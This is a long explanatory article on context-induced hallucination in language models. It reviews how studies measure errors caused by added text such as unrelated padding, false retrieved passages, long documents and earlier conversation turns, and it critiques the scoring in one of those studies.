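# Context-induced hallucination in language models beyond question answering

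## What hallucination, context and a shift of context mean

Context-induced hallucination is a failure of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model answers a question correctly when given the question alone, but gives a false or unsupported answer when other text comes before it. That text may be a retrieved document, an earlier part of the conversation, or something the model itself just wrote. Researchers have mostly studied the effect with short factual questions, which are easy to mark, but people also use the models for long conversations, bookings, code and multi-step problems. How far the findings apply to these uses depends partly on what counts as a hallucination and on what exactly changed in the context.

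### Why added text can change an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model picks one and adds it to the text. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates, where the next word might be "raise" with probability 0.6, "cut" with 0.3 and "hold" with 0.1. If a report of soaring unemployment came before that sentence, "cut" would probably overtake "raise".

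Context is everything the model reads before it produces its next token: instructions, documents, earlier turns and its own output so far. Write c for the added text, q for the question and y₁ … yₙ for the tokens of the answer. Then

P(y₁ … yₙ | c, q) = P(y₁ | c, q) × P(y₂ | c, q, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, q, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

The added text c appears in every factor. Training teaches a model, with varying success, to give irrelevant text little weight in its attention and hidden states, but the formula doesn't force that weight to zero. Each factor is also conditioned on the answer's earlier tokens, so an early wrong word affects all the later ones.

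A model needs this sensitivity to earlier text to follow an example or summarise a document, but the sensitivity persists even when the earlier text has no bearing on the request. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) define the ideal formally in *LLM Task Interference*. If the conversation so far belongs to one task and the new request to a sufficiently different one, the reply should be statistically independent of the history, given the request. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that accuracy often fell after a switch of task and sometimes rose.

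### False, unsupported, or merely wrong

The word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the term spread to automatic summaries and then to false statements in general. In this broad sense, a hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on.

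That definition covers two kinds of error. A factual error conflicts with the world, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. A faithfulness error conflicts with a source that the user or the system supplied. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary that says the Nile rises in the mountains, when the source passage says it rises in the Great Lakes region of central Africa. Specialists call a contradiction of the source "intrinsic" and an addition that can't be verified from the source "extrinsic".

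An answer can be true and still contradict the context. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, apply a stricter test. They remove the key fact from a document and count any answer other than "I don't know" as an error, even a correct one, because a correct answer must then have come from the model's memory.

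*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. By this definition, a model whose training data ended in 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. This distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained, a difficulty that *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) also raises. The distinction matters less for context-induced errors, because a model with outdated knowledge will usually be wrong both with and without the added text. When it is, the comparison does not count the error as context-induced.

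Reasoning errors are harder to classify. Huang and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a worked solution correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes x = 3. Fan and colleagues treat errors such as 1 + 1 = 3 as faulty reasoning, which they consider a separate failure. Liu and colleagues call an output a hallucination if it implies a false picture of the world. By their definition, a software agent hallucinates if it reports a "Submit" button on a page without one, but makes a planning mistake if it describes the page correctly and then takes a poor action. Two studies of identical behaviour can therefore report different hallucination rates, so it is safer to count errors of logic and arithmetic separately.

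Loss of accuracy is the loosest measure of hallucination. A score can drop because the model stated something false, but also because it abstained (declined to answer or said that it did not know), miscounted, or solved a different problem from the one it was given. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) adds distracting text to eleven benchmarks and reports how far the scores fall, but those drops don't show how often the models hallucinated.

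### The same question, alone and with context

A context-induced hallucination is one that appears when a model answers a question with a text in its context, but not when it answers the same question without the text. Both conditions are needed because a model that makes an error after reading a long document might have made the same error without it.

A model might get 20 of 100 questions wrong when it sees only the questions. With a document before each question, it might get 8 of those 20 right but 14 of the other 80 wrong.

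| | Right with context | Wrong with context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Wrong alone | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The document induces 14 errors and repairs 8, so failures rise from 20 to 26. The net rise of 6 therefore leaves out more than half of the induced errors. The rate also depends on the denominator, since 14 errors are 14% of all questions but 17.5% of the questions that the model could answer alone. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses the second denominator and keeps only questions that a model gets right without help.

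The gap between net and gross change is large in practice. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings before exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. GPT-4.1's average accuracy changed by 0.0 points. Its accuracy fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, but gains on other questions offset this loss.

That figure already allows for chance. Any such comparison has to, because models usually draw their tokens at random from the computed probabilities, so the same question can get two different answers with no change of context. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times alone and 20 times with padding, twice for each of ten different paddings. They estimated from the unpadded answers how much apparent change random drawing would produce, and subtracted it. In the example above, if 3 of the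 14 new errors would have appeared on any repeat of the question alone, the document accounts for only about 11.

Some induced errors are also not hallucinations. If the 14 consist of 3 refusals, 4 arithmetic slips and 7 false statements of fact, only the 7 false statements are hallucinations. The mix varies widely between tests. Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify the new errors that GPT-5.4 made on questions where its accuracy shifted by more than 20%. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% were wrong calculations and 7.4% were wrong facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 96.0% were wrong facts.

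Some tasks cannot be given to a model entirely "alone". Nobody can summarise a document without the document, and many replies in a conversation make no sense without the previous turn. For these tasks, the baseline is the task with only the text it requires. For a single step in a chain of reasoning, *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the mistaken fact as a separate question and puts it to the same model. If the model answers correctly, the paper calls the original mistake a context-sensitive factual hallucination.

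### What can change when the context changes

A semantic shift is a change in the context's topic or claims, not just its length. Researchers use "shift", "noise" and "irrelevant context" for at least six manipulations. The table shows each one applied to the same question, "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Manipulation | Example of the text placed before the question |
|---|---|
| Unrelated padding | A page of random letter strings |
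| Change of topic | Several answered questions about chemical symbols |
| Change of task | Film reviews, each with the label "positive" or "negative" |
| Near-topic distractor | A true sentence: Melbourne was the seat of government until 1927 |
| False statement | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" |
| The model's own earlier error | Its reply two turns before, in which Australia's parliament meets in Sydney |

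Padding is a good control because it has no meaning. Every other manipulation also makes the input longer, so an experimenter who wants to attribute an effect to the meaning of the added text should compare it with meaningless text of the same length. Padding is not harmless, though. Zhang and colleagues found measurable changes with as few as ten tokens of it.

Topic and task can change separately. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues put 20 turns of other questions from the same benchmark before each question, which changes the topic but not the task. Gupta and colleagues changed the task, for example from judging the sentiment of film reviews to answering multiple-choice algebra questions. Lee and colleagues inserted randomly chosen chat histories, which will often change both. When both change, a drop in the score does not show which change caused it.

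A distractor is any added text that does not help with the task. Lee and colleagues also use hard negatives, which are distractors that a language model writes to closely resemble a particular question without helping to answer it. Near-topic text can be entirely true. One type of question in the set built by Wang and colleagues asks for a state's minimum wage on a given date, such as California's on 1 January 2015. The true added text gives the correct figure for 1 January 2016, while the false version assigns that figure to 2015. Both point to the same wrong option, so their effects can be compared directly. Across six open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download), on questions that each model had answered correctly without added text, the models switched to that wrong option in 29.3% of cases with the true text and 75.4% with the false text. A study that pooled the two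 as "misleading context" would report a rate that depended mostly on the proportion of each.

Whether a model is wrong to follow a false statement depends on its instructions. One test item in *From Architecture to Output*, a 2026 study of where hallucination originates, gives the model a 31-line text that falsely names Sydney as the capital of Australia and tells it to answer using only that text. The answer "Sydney" is then factually wrong but faithful to the text. Without that instruction, most readers would want the model to object to the false statement.

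Errors in self-generated history, the earlier turns or steps that a model wrote and then reads back, are the hardest to study cleanly. *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* (2023) calls a hallucination "history corrupted" when invented names or things in earlier turns influence it. But a model that errs in turn one may err again in turn three simply because the subject is difficult. One way to separate these causes is to plant the error. The prompts in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) have a second model continue the reasoning with a plausible but false mathematical statement, opening with words like "I know that". Another prompt produces a step about an unrelated subject, which changes the topic within the reasoning. Planting errors gives researchers control but is less realistic, since the model might never have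 written the inserted sentence itself.

Published descriptions do not always distinguish these manipulations. *Shadows in the Attention* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its "irrelevant" context in one place as misleading material designed to elicit hallucinations, and in another as factual information unrelated to the question. More errors after misleading material would mean that models treat the context as true, while an increase after unrelated facts would mean that irrelevant text distracts them from the question, which would call for a different remedy.

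### Question answering, dialogue and reasoning

In question answering, the model gets a question, perhaps with a document, and gives an answer that someone can compare with a reference answer. A hallucination is a wrong answer presented as fact or, where the answer must come from the document, one that the document does not support. Declining to answer does not count as hallucination. The term fits multiple-choice tests a little less well, because the model only picks a letter and makes no claim in words.

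Dialogue generation means producing the next reply in a conversation. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides it into task-oriented systems, which do things like book restaurants or check calendars, and open-domain systems, which converse for its own sake. A reply is a hallucination if it contradicts the conversation or the supplied knowledge, or if neither can verify it. *HalluDial* (2024) gives its annotating model nearly the same rule. Applied strictly, the rule would count much harmless small talk as hallucination, so the survey allows more tolerance in chat. The categories in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) also cover replies that contradict what the model said before and replies that fail to answer the question.

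*DialFork* (2026) defines a procedural hallucination as a booking system skipping a step, repeating one or taking them in the wrong order, which can happen without the system saying anything false. In one example, a user who wants to view an apartment gives his name, and the system should next ask which apartment. This definition is wider than the usual one for hallucination, and closer to a failure to follow instructions.

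Multi-turn question answering is only one setting for studying context-induced hallucination. The benchmark by Fan and colleagues contains 950 conversations, each of which opens with a question about law, research, medicine or coding. A second model then plays the user and asks follow-up questions. Outside coding, the model must cite sources, and a claim counts as hallucinated if the cited work does not exist or does not support it. This gives a rate per claim, which is not comparable with a rate per response. In coding, invented packages and functions count as hallucinations. The benchmark is a demanding test of long conversations in which someone wants information, but it includes no bookings or casual conversation, so its results by themselves do not show how models perform in those uses.

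In multi-step reasoning, the model writes a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that leads to its final answer, and each step becomes context for the next. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) marks a step as hallucinated if it introduces incorrect or unsupported information. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also includes misapplied logic, and describes a scheme with six classes of hallucination, one of which is calculation errors. Under either definition, the final answer doesn't reliably show whether the steps contain hallucinations. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that correctly rejects a mortgage application but gives the limit on a ratio as 0.7 when it is actually 0.6. A test that checks only the decision would score this response as correct.

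## Experiments that add context to single questions

Short factual questions suit this kind of experiment because a researcher can keep the question fixed and change only the text before it. Two studies that added more and more text reached opposite results. In one, nearly every answer eventually contained a hallucination, while in the other, error rates stayed flat over hundreds of turns. The results differ partly because of what the added text contained, and probably also because of a flaw in how the first study scored its answers.

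### Fifteen rounds of added snippets

In a study published in May 2025, Wei and colleagues tested six open-weight models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. GPT-4o wrote short snippets for each question, and human reviewers edited them. The models saw one snippet before the question in the first round and one more in each later round, up to fifteen. "Relevant" snippets were on the question's topic and mostly accurate, with a few subtle errors. The paper is inconsistent about the "irrelevant" snippets, describing them as misleading in one part and as off-topic in another.

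The main result is a response-level rate, the share of answers with at least one hallucination. Three automatic detectors compare each answer with TruthfulQA's reference answers:

- BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, flags an answer that scores below 0.7.
- An entity check flags an answer with any name, number or technical term that the references lack.
- An inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, flags an answer that no reference supports.

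An answer counts as hallucinated if it has at least one flag. On the irrelevant track, the hallucination rate was between 0.88 and 0.96 after one snippet and reached 1.00 for all six models by round 5. Taken literally, this means that all six models hallucinated on every question after five irrelevant snippets. On the relevant track, the rate ended near 0.90. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, went from 0.78 to about 0.90.

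### Problems in the published results

The design included a round 0 with no snippets, but the results table starts at round 1. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how many of the hallucinations the snippets induced. Small models often repeat popular misconceptions even without added snippets, and the detectors flag some true answers. For example, the entity check flags a correct answer if it includes a correct date that the references leave out. Combining the detectors with "or" raises the false alarm rate further, because an answer is flagged if any detector flags it. If each of three independent detectors wrongly flagged 30% of good answers, the combination would flag 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

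The sample also looks much smaller than 817 questions. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.02, which is what 50 questions would give. A sample of 817 could not produce 0.9000, since 735 out of 817 is 0.8996 and 736 is 0.9009. With 50 questions, the rise for Falcon 3 7B from 0.82 to 0.90 on the relevant track is a difference of four answers. Even if those four got worse and no other answer changed, a sign test would give p = 0.125, which is weak evidence of a real increase.

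The rise was also not steady, although the abstract calls it monotonic. Falcon 3 7B reached 0.98 in round 11 and fell back to 0.90 in round 15. For Llama 3 8B, the paper's text reports a rise from about 0.90 to 0.94, but the table shows 0.90 in both the first and last rounds. The claim that larger models are more sensitive to context rests on gaps such as the two-answer difference between the two Qwen models (0.94 against 0.90).

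The BERTScore figures are stranger. The average never falls below 0.81, so a detector with a cut-off of 0.7 can rarely have fired, and the other two must have produced nearly all the detections. At rounds 9 and 15, five models have the same averages, 0.8228 on the relevant track and 0.8119 on the irrelevant track. Models that write different answers should not agree to four decimal places. The rows for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B match in all ten figures at rounds 7 and 15.

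One explanation is that the scored text included the prompt as well as the answer. Common software for running open-weight models returns both as one text, and the experimenter has to remove the prompt. BERTScore usually processes only the first few hundred tokens of a text. If the snippets came first, after several rounds it would have processed only snippets, which were the same for every model. Including the prompt would also explain why ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference, fell from 0.120 to 0.018 for Falcon 3 7B. That is roughly the drop expected if the scored text grew by one snippet per round. A prompt full of unrelated names would also fail the entity check every time, whatever the model answered.

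This is an inference from the printed numbers, and one column fits it badly. On the irrelevant track, the share of hallucinated sentences within each response fell from about 0.60 to 0.48. If the inference were right, the detectors should have flagged sentence after sentence when the snippets were unrelated. A copying mistake might explain the identical rows. But until someone rescores the answers, the rates of 0.90 and 1.00 are not good evidence that added text raises hallucination. This objection does not apply to the study's measurements of drift in the models' internal activations.

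### Four hundred questions in one chat

In the French conference paper *Robustesse des LLM dans les contextes longs, hallucinations et détection*, Jara--Mikolajczak, Lavergne and colleagues (2026) added much simpler text. They asked models general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset one after another in a single chat, so each new question followed all the earlier questions and answers. The topic changed constantly while the task stayed the same. Any response that didn't match any answer on a list of accepted answers counted as a hallucination. Refusals were rare, so the hallucination rate is close to the rate of false claims.

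The seven open-weight models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their error rates ranged from about 18% for Gemma 3 27B to 76% for Gemma 3 1B, but none showed a trend over 400 turns, or about 13,000 tokens. By the end of its chat, about three quarters of the earlier answers in Gemma 3 1B's context were wrong, yet it made errors no more often than before. This counts against a simple snowball effect, in which every wrong answer makes another more likely, at least when the questions are unrelated.

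The published curves average over 20 turns, which could hide a jump in the first few. A second experiment addresses this. The researchers asked each model the same 100 held-out questions after histories of 0, 5,000, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 tokens. Error rates stayed about level up to 75,000 tokens. At 100,000, they rose for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B but stayed about level for Gemma 3 12B and 27B.

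In the French study, long chats on mixed topics did not make these models less accurate overall, but with 100 questions, a change of a few points would be hard to see. The study also reports only averages, so some answers may have gone from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right. Such changes cancelled out for GPT-4.1 in the experiment with random letter strings.

The same paper then tested an "oracle" version of the chat, in which the dataset's reference answer replaced every earlier reply, whether right or wrong. All seven models did worse, although the change should have helped if their past mistakes were causing new ones.

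| Model | Error rate after its own answers | Error rate after correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 76% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47% | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50% | 61% |

Jara--Mikolajczak and colleagues suggest that the reference answers, though correct, differ from what the model would have written in style, format and the knowledge they contain, and that this mismatch may disturb the model's internal representations. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the replacement changed both the correctness and the style of the answers. Alternatively, a history of one-word answers may lead the model to reply just as briefly, leaving it no room to work towards an answer. The researchers consider the replacement too drastic to isolate the effect of correction,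 and propose replacing only the wrong replies or deleting the questions that the model got wrong.

A better control would hold the style constant. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes such a design, in which each task appears without context and with misleading, correct and irrelevant context. The correct context matches the misleading one in style, source type and apparent confidence, and the irrelevant context has a similar length and framing. Any difference in results between the three kinds of context then comes from what the text asserts.

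### Passages that support a wrong answer

Many chat systems search for documents and place passages from them before the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Most of the evidence about false context comes from experiments on this method.

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) used 3,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two standard datasets with supporting passages. GPT-4.1 mini wrote misleading versions of the passages. Three models (Fanar 1 9B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B) then answered each question 15 times each with no passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 mini also served as the judge model. The share of right answers per question clustered near 1 with correct passages and near 0 with misleading ones. Without a passage, it was spread between the two. The paper plots these distributions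 but gives no error rates.

The models also showed no more uncertainty when a false passage turned a right answer into a wrong one. In one example, Qwen 2.5 7B names Joe Biden as president of the United States when given only the question. When the prompt also includes an invented sentence saying that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, the model names Oliver Trump, with higher token scores than it had for Biden.

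The instructions complicate this result. The extended version, *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), prints the prompts. The model was instructed to answer only from the supplied sources when it was given a passage, and just to give a short, direct answer when it wasn't. A model that repeated a false passage was therefore following instructions, and its answer was false but faithful to the source.

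The same is true of *From Architecture to Output*, whose questions open with "According to the text". Its pilot put false versions of 24 simple facts into nine-sentence texts, with three texts per fact. Four of the five small models gave the false version in at least 70 of 72 trials, although each had answered correctly on 20 or more of the 24 facts when asked directly. The fifth, Mamba 1.4B, gave it in only 17 trials.

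Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by not telling the models how to use the passage. The models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, chose from five options, including "Insufficient information". False passages still misled them in 75.4% of cases, so obedience to an explicit instruction can't be the whole explanation. The test format may have raised that rate, since the models had to reply with a single letter and the experimenters switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode.

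The October 2026 study also tested misleading passages alongside a correct one. Adding the correct passage reduced how often true passages about the wrong date, place or entity misled the models, from 29.3% to 0.9% of the time. False passages still misled them 21.0% of the time. That rate was 3.9% when the correct passage came first and 38.1% when the false passage came first. The passages were identical in both orders, so the effect of a context does not depend on truth and relevance alone.

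Models can recognise that a passage does not apply to a question and still be misled by it. Wang and colleagues asked the models, as a separate task on 200 questions, whether the true but inapplicable passage applied. The models correctly rejected 62.4% of the passages. When they had to answer the questions whose passages they had rejected, they still chose the wrong answer the passage pointed to 20.3% of the time. Telling the models to use only applicable context, and otherwise to abstain, roughly halved these errors, mostly through abstentions, but accuracy fell even when the correct passage was present.

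*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested abstention in three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). The models received five passages per question and had to state in each reply whether they chose to answer or abstain. In the "missing" condition, all five passages were close to the topic but lacked the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one of the five was a correct passage whose answer had been replaced with a plausible wrong one. For example, a passage that credited the singer Tami Lynn with a song was changed to credit Anne Archer.

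When explicitly told to abstain if the context was not enough, the models answered at most 3% of the questions in the missing condition and 41.6% in the misleading condition. Of the answers in the misleading condition, 63% repeated the planted error (about 26% of all the questions in that condition), and only 3% were correct.

The benchmark's error rate for this condition needs careful interpretation because it counts every answer as a failure, even a correct one. It is also debatable whether the prompt asked for abstention. The models had instructions to rely on the passages, and the altered passage appeared to answer the question. Setiawan points out that the prompt tests whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct. Asking the models to reason about sufficiency before answering made little difference. A second check, which compared each answer with the one the model gave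 without passages, cut the answer rate to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers.

### Passages that do not contain the answer

A passage can be accurate and on topic without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer, and insufficient otherwise. By this definition, a passage with a wrong answer can be sufficient. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort question-passage pairs into the two groups, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

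In the study, models abstained less when they had passages, but by very different amounts. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstentions fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Gemini's figure comes from FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, where abstaining without a source is sensible. Many of the extra answers were correct, but some were wrong. This is a second route to context-induced hallucination. A model that would have said "I don't know" guesses when given context, so the context can lead to a wrong answer without replacing a correct one.

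In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a Google summary of the same research, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The first figure seems to cover all the questions, and the second only those with insufficient context. Questions for which a search fails to find an answer are probably harder than average, so the 56-point gap does not measure the effect of adding the passages.

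The same caution applies to the results on the 115 human-labelled examples, 63 with sufficient passages and 52 without:

| Model | Hallucinated, sufficient passages | Hallucinated, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% |

GPT-4o's two percentages each represent eight wrong answers. For Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the difference is too large to dismiss as noise, but the two columns contain different questions because Joren and colleagues did not test the same questions with each kind of passage.

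Setiawan did make that comparison, and the small models in that study almost never guessed when the answer was missing, most likely because the set-up told them to abstain and gave them a field for doing so. Insufficient passages can lead to guessing, but how often they do depends heavily on how easy the prompt makes it to decline.

### Passages that reduce hallucination

People use retrieval because correct passages help models answer questions, and these experiments support this. Mistral 7B, one of the weaker models Joren and colleagues tested, hallucinated on 60.4% of HotpotQA questions without passages and 44.2% with them. Its correct answers rose from 32% to 46.6%, and its abstentions hardly changed. The passages came from an ordinary search and included the useless results.

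On MuSiQue, whose questions require the model to combine several facts, the same approach of always supplying passages had a more mixed effect. Correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%, but hallucinations fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%, because abstentions also dropped, from 29.8% to 11.8%. Reporting only accuracy or only hallucinations would hide the difference between the large gain in accuracy and the small drop in hallucinations.

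Even insufficient passages can help. Joren and colleagues found that models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of questions with insufficient context. The models could have answered many of these without the passage. In other cases, the passage cleared up an ambiguity in the question or supplied one missing link in a chain of facts. Joren and colleagues also tried to train Mistral to abstain more by replacing some of the training answers with "I don't know", but the trained model hallucinated more than the original did with the same passages. In one version, the hallucination rate on HotpotQA was 57.6%, compared with 44.2% for the original model.

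### Facts buried in a very long text

The remaining manipulation leaves the needed information in place and changes how much text surrounds it. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a series of novels about 2 million tokens long, which they shortened to fit each model. A model could not have learned these facts in training, so the questions have no version without context, and the study can't identify context-induced hallucinations in the strict sense. It measures whether errors increase with the length of the text and vary with the position of the facts.

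Four commercial models from 2025, chosen for their cost-efficiency, answered 30 questions per text. Some questions asked for a stated fact, some for an inference from the facts, and some for information the text did not contain. The "faithfulness" score is calculated from the last group, and 100% means no fabrication. GPT-5 mini graded the answers, and a human grader agreed with it on 59 of the 60 answers they both graded.

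Longer texts reduced recall more than they increased fabrication. Claude 4.5 Haiku found 78.7% of stated facts on average and 68.0% when the text filled its context window. GPT-5 mini found 96.4% on average and 89.0% at full length, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed near 99%. Faithfulness fell less, by 0.5 to 5.2 points at full length. All four models fabricated answers to 13% to 26% of the relevant questions, but at similar rates in shorter texts. The standard prompt may have encouraged fabrication, since it asked for the most logical answer the text allowed if the information was not stated outright.

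A stricter prompt, which included the instruction "Don't make it up", raised GPT-5 mini's faithfulness from 74.1% to 89.8%. But the model also denied more often that facts were present when they were, and at full length its recall of stated facts fell from 89% to 72%. DeepSeek gained 4.5 points of faithfulness and lost less than one point of recall, and the other two models barely changed. Measured by accuracy alone, the stricter prompt would have appeared to harm GPT-5 mini, although it cut the model's fabrications by more than half.

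In the most dramatic result, GPT-5 mini, given the text at full length, recalled all ten facts when most of them lay near the beginning and the end, and none when they clustered in the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili report p = 0.00001 for the difference, but that calculation treats the ten answers as independent. The model wrote all ten in a single response to a single text, so missing the cluster once would mean missing every fact. Repeated runs with different facts and positions would show whether the total failure is typical. The broader experiment on position, which covered 100 combinations of length and depth, gives firmer support for the weaker claim that some models recall facts from the middle of a long text less well.

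### Which additions raise the error rate

Across these experiments, the best predictor of harm is whether the added text offers a competing answer to the question, and the amount of added text matters much less.

| Text added | Effect in question answering | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions with the model's own answers | Average error rate about level up to 75,000 tokens | Jara--Mikolajczak and colleagues |
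| The same questions with reference answers | Errors up by 3 to 11 points | Jara--Mikolajczak and colleagues |
| True passage about another date, place or entity | 29.3% of correct answers switch to the wrong one it suggests | Wang and colleagues |
| False passage | 75.4% of correct answers switch | Wang and colleagues |
| False passage together with a correct one | 3.9% or 38.1% switch, depending on the order | Wang and colleagues |
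| Passages without the answer | At most 3% answered, with an instruction to abstain | Setiawan |
| Passages from an ordinary search | Hallucination down from 60.4% to 44.2% for Mistral 7B on HotpotQA | Joren and colleagues |
| Long narrative around the needed facts | Recall falls for two of four models, fabrication changes less | Ebrahimzadeh and Salili |

The reference answers in the TriviaQA chats are the clearest exception. They were true and offered no competing answer to the next question, yet every model made more errors. Something about the form of a context can therefore also cause errors, but no experiment here isolates what it is.

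This pattern helps interpret the results of Wei and colleagues. Their relevant snippets contained subtle errors about the question itself, so some increase in hallucination would be unsurprising, though its size is unknown. A large increase from their irrelevant snippets is also credible if those snippets were misleading. If they were just unrelated facts, a hallucination rate of 1.00 would conflict sharply with the flat error rates in the TriviaQA chats, and the scoring fault would be the more likely explanation.

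None of these experiments tested the strongest models of 2026. The large effects of false passages appeared in models with at most 32 billion parameters, most of which answered without a reasoning trace. Stronger models may resist a planted error better. They may also follow a supplied source more closely, which would improve their accuracy when the passage is correct without reducing the errors that false passages cause.

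## Conversations: error rates by turn and experiments with altered histories

In a conversation, much of the text before each new question is the model's own earlier replies. If a model invents a court case in its first reply, the case is still in the context when the user asks a second question, and the model may cite it again or reason from it. Some researchers count the errors at each turn of unaltered conversations, which measures how often users would encounter errors but doesn't show what causes them. Others keep the final question fixed and change only the conversation before it.

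### Three-turn conversations with cited claims

Fan and colleagues took the first approach in February 2026. Each conversation has three turns: the opening question and two follow-ups from the second model, which plays the user. For each of law, research and medicine, they used 100 opening questions and checked up to five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 claims per model. For coding, they used all 200 opening questions and checked 600 whole replies per model.

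The table gives hallucination rates for some of the models, averaged over the three turns. All of these models came out in the second half of 2025.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
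| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

The first three columns are claim-level rates and the last is a response-level rate, so the paper's averages across all four subjects (60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 without search, for example) mix two quantities. Claims lacked support in the cited source more often than they had a wrong reference, so some of the flagged claims may be true. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave a wrong reference for 28.1% of claims, while 73.8% lacked support.

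Adding search results to the context mostly reduced errors here. With web search, GPT-5.2's rate of wrong references on research questions fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and its rate of unsupported claims fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same two rates fell further, from 38.6% to 7.0% and from 83.9% to 29.5%. The overall error rate was 2 or 3 percentage points higher with search for GPT-5.2 in law and Claude in coding, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

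### Why the rates change from turn to turn

The rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine but fell in coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models conditioning on their own earlier mistakes, an effect known as self-conditioning. As evidence, they counted how many wrong references from the first replies to research questions reappeared later. The share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166).

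These numbers are too small to account for much of the later error. The judge sampled at most 1,000 claims per model from the second and third turns of the research conversations. If each repeated reference supported one of those claims, repeats would make up between 1% and 3.4% of them. Repetition also doesn't necessarily raise the error rate. If a model makes 30 errors per 100 claims in its first reply, then repeats 5 of them and adds 25 new ones per 100 claims in its second, the rate is the same in both. A model might also have invented the same reference in a fresh chat on the same topic. However, an early mistake can cause a different mistake later, which a count of repeated references would miss.

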